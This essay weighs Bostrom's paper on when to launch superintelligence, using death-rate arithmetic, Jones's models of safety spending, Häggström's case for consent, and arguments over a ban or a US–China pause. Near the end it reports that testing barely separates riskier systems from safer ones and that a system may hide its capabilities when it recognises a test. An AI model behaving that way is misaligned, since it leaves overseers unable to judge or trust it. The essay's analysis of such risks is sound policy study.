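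Because ordinary death is so common, it also justifies a much riskier launch. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year, Binder's rule justifies launching at a risk of up to 1% when the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, and up to 20% when the yearly death rate is 2.5%. Once ordinary death is counted, the disputed forecasts of catastrophe hardly matter. Adding a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe raises the threshold from 20% to 20.6%, and adding 0.2% raises it to 21.3%.

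At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.76% of the world's population. Bostrom got his higher figure of 2.5% by spreading deaths evenly over time, as if a child and a 90-year-old were equally likely to die this year. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so his model exaggerates the harm of a short delay about threefold.

| Background risk | Yearly rate | Launch when the risk is | Wait if it starts at 50% |
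|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe, near Ord's estimate | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |
| Ordinary death, at today's actual rate | 0.76% | 7% | 20 years |
| Ordinary death, as Bostrom models it | 2.5% | 20% | 9 years |

The 20-year wait is a little too long, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. The correction still roughly doubles the best wait in this example. If the risk starts at 20%, the correction moves the best launch date from now to nine or ten years from now.

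Bostrom's baseline is certain, but nobody knows whether his remedy, a superintelligence that stops aging, is possible. His case for speed can survive a small chance of success if the gain is centuries of life, but it can't survive a modest gain. If a safe launch had only a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise changed nothing, the launch threshold in his formula would fall only from 18.6% to about 15%. If the launch were certain to work but added just 20 years, the threshold would be about 6%.

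Progress against aging without superintelligence would also weaken the case, as Bostrom acknowledges. One reader complained that he never estimates how likely such progress is, though he varies almost everything else. Others brought up cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress on either aging or cryonics would be a reason to wait longer. He thought current freezing methods might already be good enough, but hardly anybody wants to use them.

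### Jones on growth and safety

Long life also matters a great deal in the work of the Stanford economist Charles Jones. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reviews two of his earlier models. In the first, from 2016, people value their lives more as they get richer, so it can be best to slow or even stop a dangerous technology. With the second, from 2024, Jones asked what risk of extinction people should accept for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. He was surprised to find that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced death rates.

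The assumptions in the 2025 paper help explain why growth alone justifies much less risk. Jones values an American's remaining life at $10 million, about 180 times what the average person consumes in a year. With 40 years left, each year of life is worth about 4.5 years of consumption. In his formula, extra consumption adds less and less to well-being, so even infinite wealth would raise that figure only to 5.5. At those values, no amount of growth would be worth more than about an 18% risk of death. The value of extra years of life has no such limit unless people discount them.

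Jones now asks how much to spend on safety if AI is coming anyway. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's economic output per person. His main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for the ten years, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%.

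Across a wide range of assumptions, Jones finds that optimal spending averages more than 8% of GDP, and that spending at least 1%, about $290 billion a year in the United States, is worthwhile in most cases. The exceptions are mostly cases where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. These calculations give no weight to future generations. Jones has to guess how much each dollar reduces the risk, and this is the least certain number in the paper.

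Bostrom's result is useful to people on both sides of the argument about speed. Suppose more spending doubled the pace of safety research, so that the launch risk fell by 20% a year instead of 10%. With his 2.5% death rate and a launch risk that starts at 50%, the best wait would fall from about nine years to seven and a half, and the risk at launch would fall from 20% to 11%. People who want superintelligence soon for the sake of their own health should therefore be among the strongest supporters of funding that research.

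### The people who would come later

Bostrom's critics on LessWrong objected most strongly to his leaving out future people. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, argued that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble the species on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that the implications of the person-affecting view are worth working out because it might be one part of a sensible moral outlook, though he doesn't endorse it as the whole truth. He added that governments care much more about their present citizens than about people who might live in future millennia.

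Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. He was confident that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive lived out a happy life. He seems to be right about what most people believe, and even a little concern for the future greatly changes Bostrom's results.

Another reader rebuilt the model to see by how much. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait for a purely selfish person is eight months, with a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations would wait 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%, and still expect to live 1,008 years. The true sacrifice would be smaller, because the model has about a quarter of today's population dying during the wait, while at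 actual death rates under a tenth would die. The reader also found a mistake in one of Bostrom's tables, where a wait of 14.3 years should be 31.4.

### What people want besides more years

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people also want their children to be happy, the world to continue and their surroundings to make sense to them. On children, Bostrom replied that a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may also want an earlier one for hers. These wishes may roughly cancel out among the living, but unborn grandchildren have no dying relatives for whom they would want an earlier launch.

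Many people don't seem to want a very long life. Bostrom considers the view that a life is complete at about 70, and admits that it would make the best wait for superintelligence significantly longer. He rejects it because old age today brings illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their remaining time, but poor evidence that they would gamble with it, since most of these patients would trade so little of it for a large benefit.

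Bostrom's models also include no outcome worse than death. A commenter, cousin_it, worried that the powerful might align a superintelligence to themselves and keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. *Nick Bostrom: Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a short summary on LessWrong, makes the related point that most people can easily imagine their political enemies winning permanently. Adding such outcomes to the models would lower the acceptable risk, and they may be more likely if developers rush.

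### Who gains, and who agreed

In Bostrom's averages, everyone who survives the launch gets the longer life. One reader considered a case in which only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires do, which would raise humanity's average life expectancy by about four and a half hours. If instead a tenth of the population lived 1,400 years and the rest gained nothing, the average would be 176 years. A launch would then raise average life expectancy at any risk below 77%, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no benefit. Bostrom notes that the people and countries that build a superintelligence might benefit more than others, but treats this as outside the paper's scope.

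Even with equal access to treatment, people would want different launch dates. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a launch, so launching this year rather than next would make them almost no safer. For an 80-year-old with heart disease, an early launch may be the only chance of treatment. Bostrom argues that a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should launch earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose. The LessWrong summary gives another reason to expect haste, which is that old people hold much of the political power in the West.

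The comparison with surgery fails here, because a surgeon operates on one patient, who has agreed to it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had already raised the question of consent in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the driver, who at least asks his passengers, AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

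Häggström asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He doesn't think everyone should have a veto, as a patient does, because that would stop almost any large project. He also warns against accepting a small risk one product at a time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI development as a whole. If companies took a 2% risk with each new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

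Bostrom's paper shocked Häggström, who in *Full speed ahead!* calls its restriction to people alive today a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish an argument for speed and then disown it. He says most people would think someone was crazy to offer them a thousand years of life at a 95% risk of killing everyone. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches a superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

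Bostrom answered a similar point from Kulveit by saying that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but somebody can still work out the odds to inform it. He also expects that the actual decision process won't be very legitimate, so he wants to know which way to nudge it. That is a reasonable defense of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anybody the right to act on the result, because people can gain on average even if billions of them would have refused.

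The strongest point in Bostrom's favor here is that not everyone consents to a delay either. A woman who will die of cancer next year has not agreed to a pause. But most moral traditions treat killing people as worse than failing to rescue them, and a vote could at least take her interests into account, while a company that launches on its own authority gives nobody else a say.

### The case for a ban

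Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. By Bostrom's account, they want a worldwide treaty with no end date that bans advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. But they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, and suggest that genetically enhanced geniuses might help humanity do so safely.

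Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Bostrom less about values than it seems. In his simplest timing model, with a starting risk of 99%, the best wait is 16 years if research reduces the risk by 10% a year, and 36 years if it reduces it by 1%. If research achieves nothing, the world should never launch. If a 20-year ban would cut the risk from 99% to 10%, it would raise a person's chance of living to see a safe superintelligence from 1% to about 55%, even with Bostrom's high death rate. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's odds and cares only about staying alive should support such a ban.

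The dispute depends on how dangerous a launch would be and how fast that danger can fall. Bostrom's paper treats both as inputs and gives no reason to put the starting risk at 20% rather than 99%. Yudkowsky and Soares would need to show that a launch would almost certainly end in catastrophe. If the starting risk were 20%, a ban lasting several decades would deprive most of today's old people of their chance at a longer life, for a much smaller gain in safety than if catastrophe were nearly certain.

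### Whether anybody can wait

A government can choose the best waiting time only if its rivals wait too. Bostrom says that it is unclear which company is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. The leading company could use those months for extra safety work without anyone's permission. Bostrom finds this kind of pause fairly attractive because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. On his schedule, three and a half months would cut a 50% risk to 35%.

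Another year's delay would cut the risk from 35% to 26%. That drop would save about 700 million lives on average, while about 62 million people would die of ordinary causes during the year. The delay would be worthwhile at any starting risk above about 4%. But the leader would need its competitors to stop as well, because its delay would save nobody if a rival launched in the meantime.

The main players have not sounded ready to stop. Anthropic's Dario Amodei described the dangers of AI at length in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, but Häggström points out that he still insisted on pressing ahead and ended with "We have no time to lose." The Trump administration called its 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*. China proposed an international body for AI cooperation the same month but kept building up its own industry. That October, critics including the AI pioneers Geoffrey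 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public strongly supports it.

Bostrom suggests a more limited agreement between the United States and China. If their projects were about equally advanced, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centers were idle. This looks feasible at first, because such centers are hard to hide and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, but it would get harder with time. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given system every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban research on algorithms partly for this kind of reason, but inspectors would find that research harder to detect than large stocks of chips.

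A pause also has to make the launch safer, which depends on how people use the time. Bostrom expects early pauses to achieve less, because the system to be launched doesn't exist yet. Even with a finished system, testing may not reveal much. In one of his models, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time, and one with a 10% chance passes 90% of the time, so a single pass barely distinguishes them. Häggström adds that a system clever enough to recognize a test might hide what it can do. Governments that agree to a pause should therefore decide beforehand what evidence would end it.

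Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways that a pause could backfire. Governments might exempt their militaries, work might move to less careful countries, or cheap hardware might accumulate and make later progress more sudden. One reader objected that most of these describe a failed pause, and that a proper one would be worldwide and last until there was agreement on safety. But no government can guarantee that a pause will succeed, so it has to allow for failure, as it should allow for a race going badly.

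One of these failures, which Bostrom fears, is that a short pause could become a permanent ban, perhaps because each new set of leaders is young and healthy enough to prefer waiting. Applying his model with his 1.3-year pause, his 2.5% death rate and no discounting gives a limit on how likely this can be before the pause stops raising life expectancy. If the launch risk starts at 50%, the limit is about a 31% chance of the pause becoming permanent. If the risk starts at 20%, it is about 8%.
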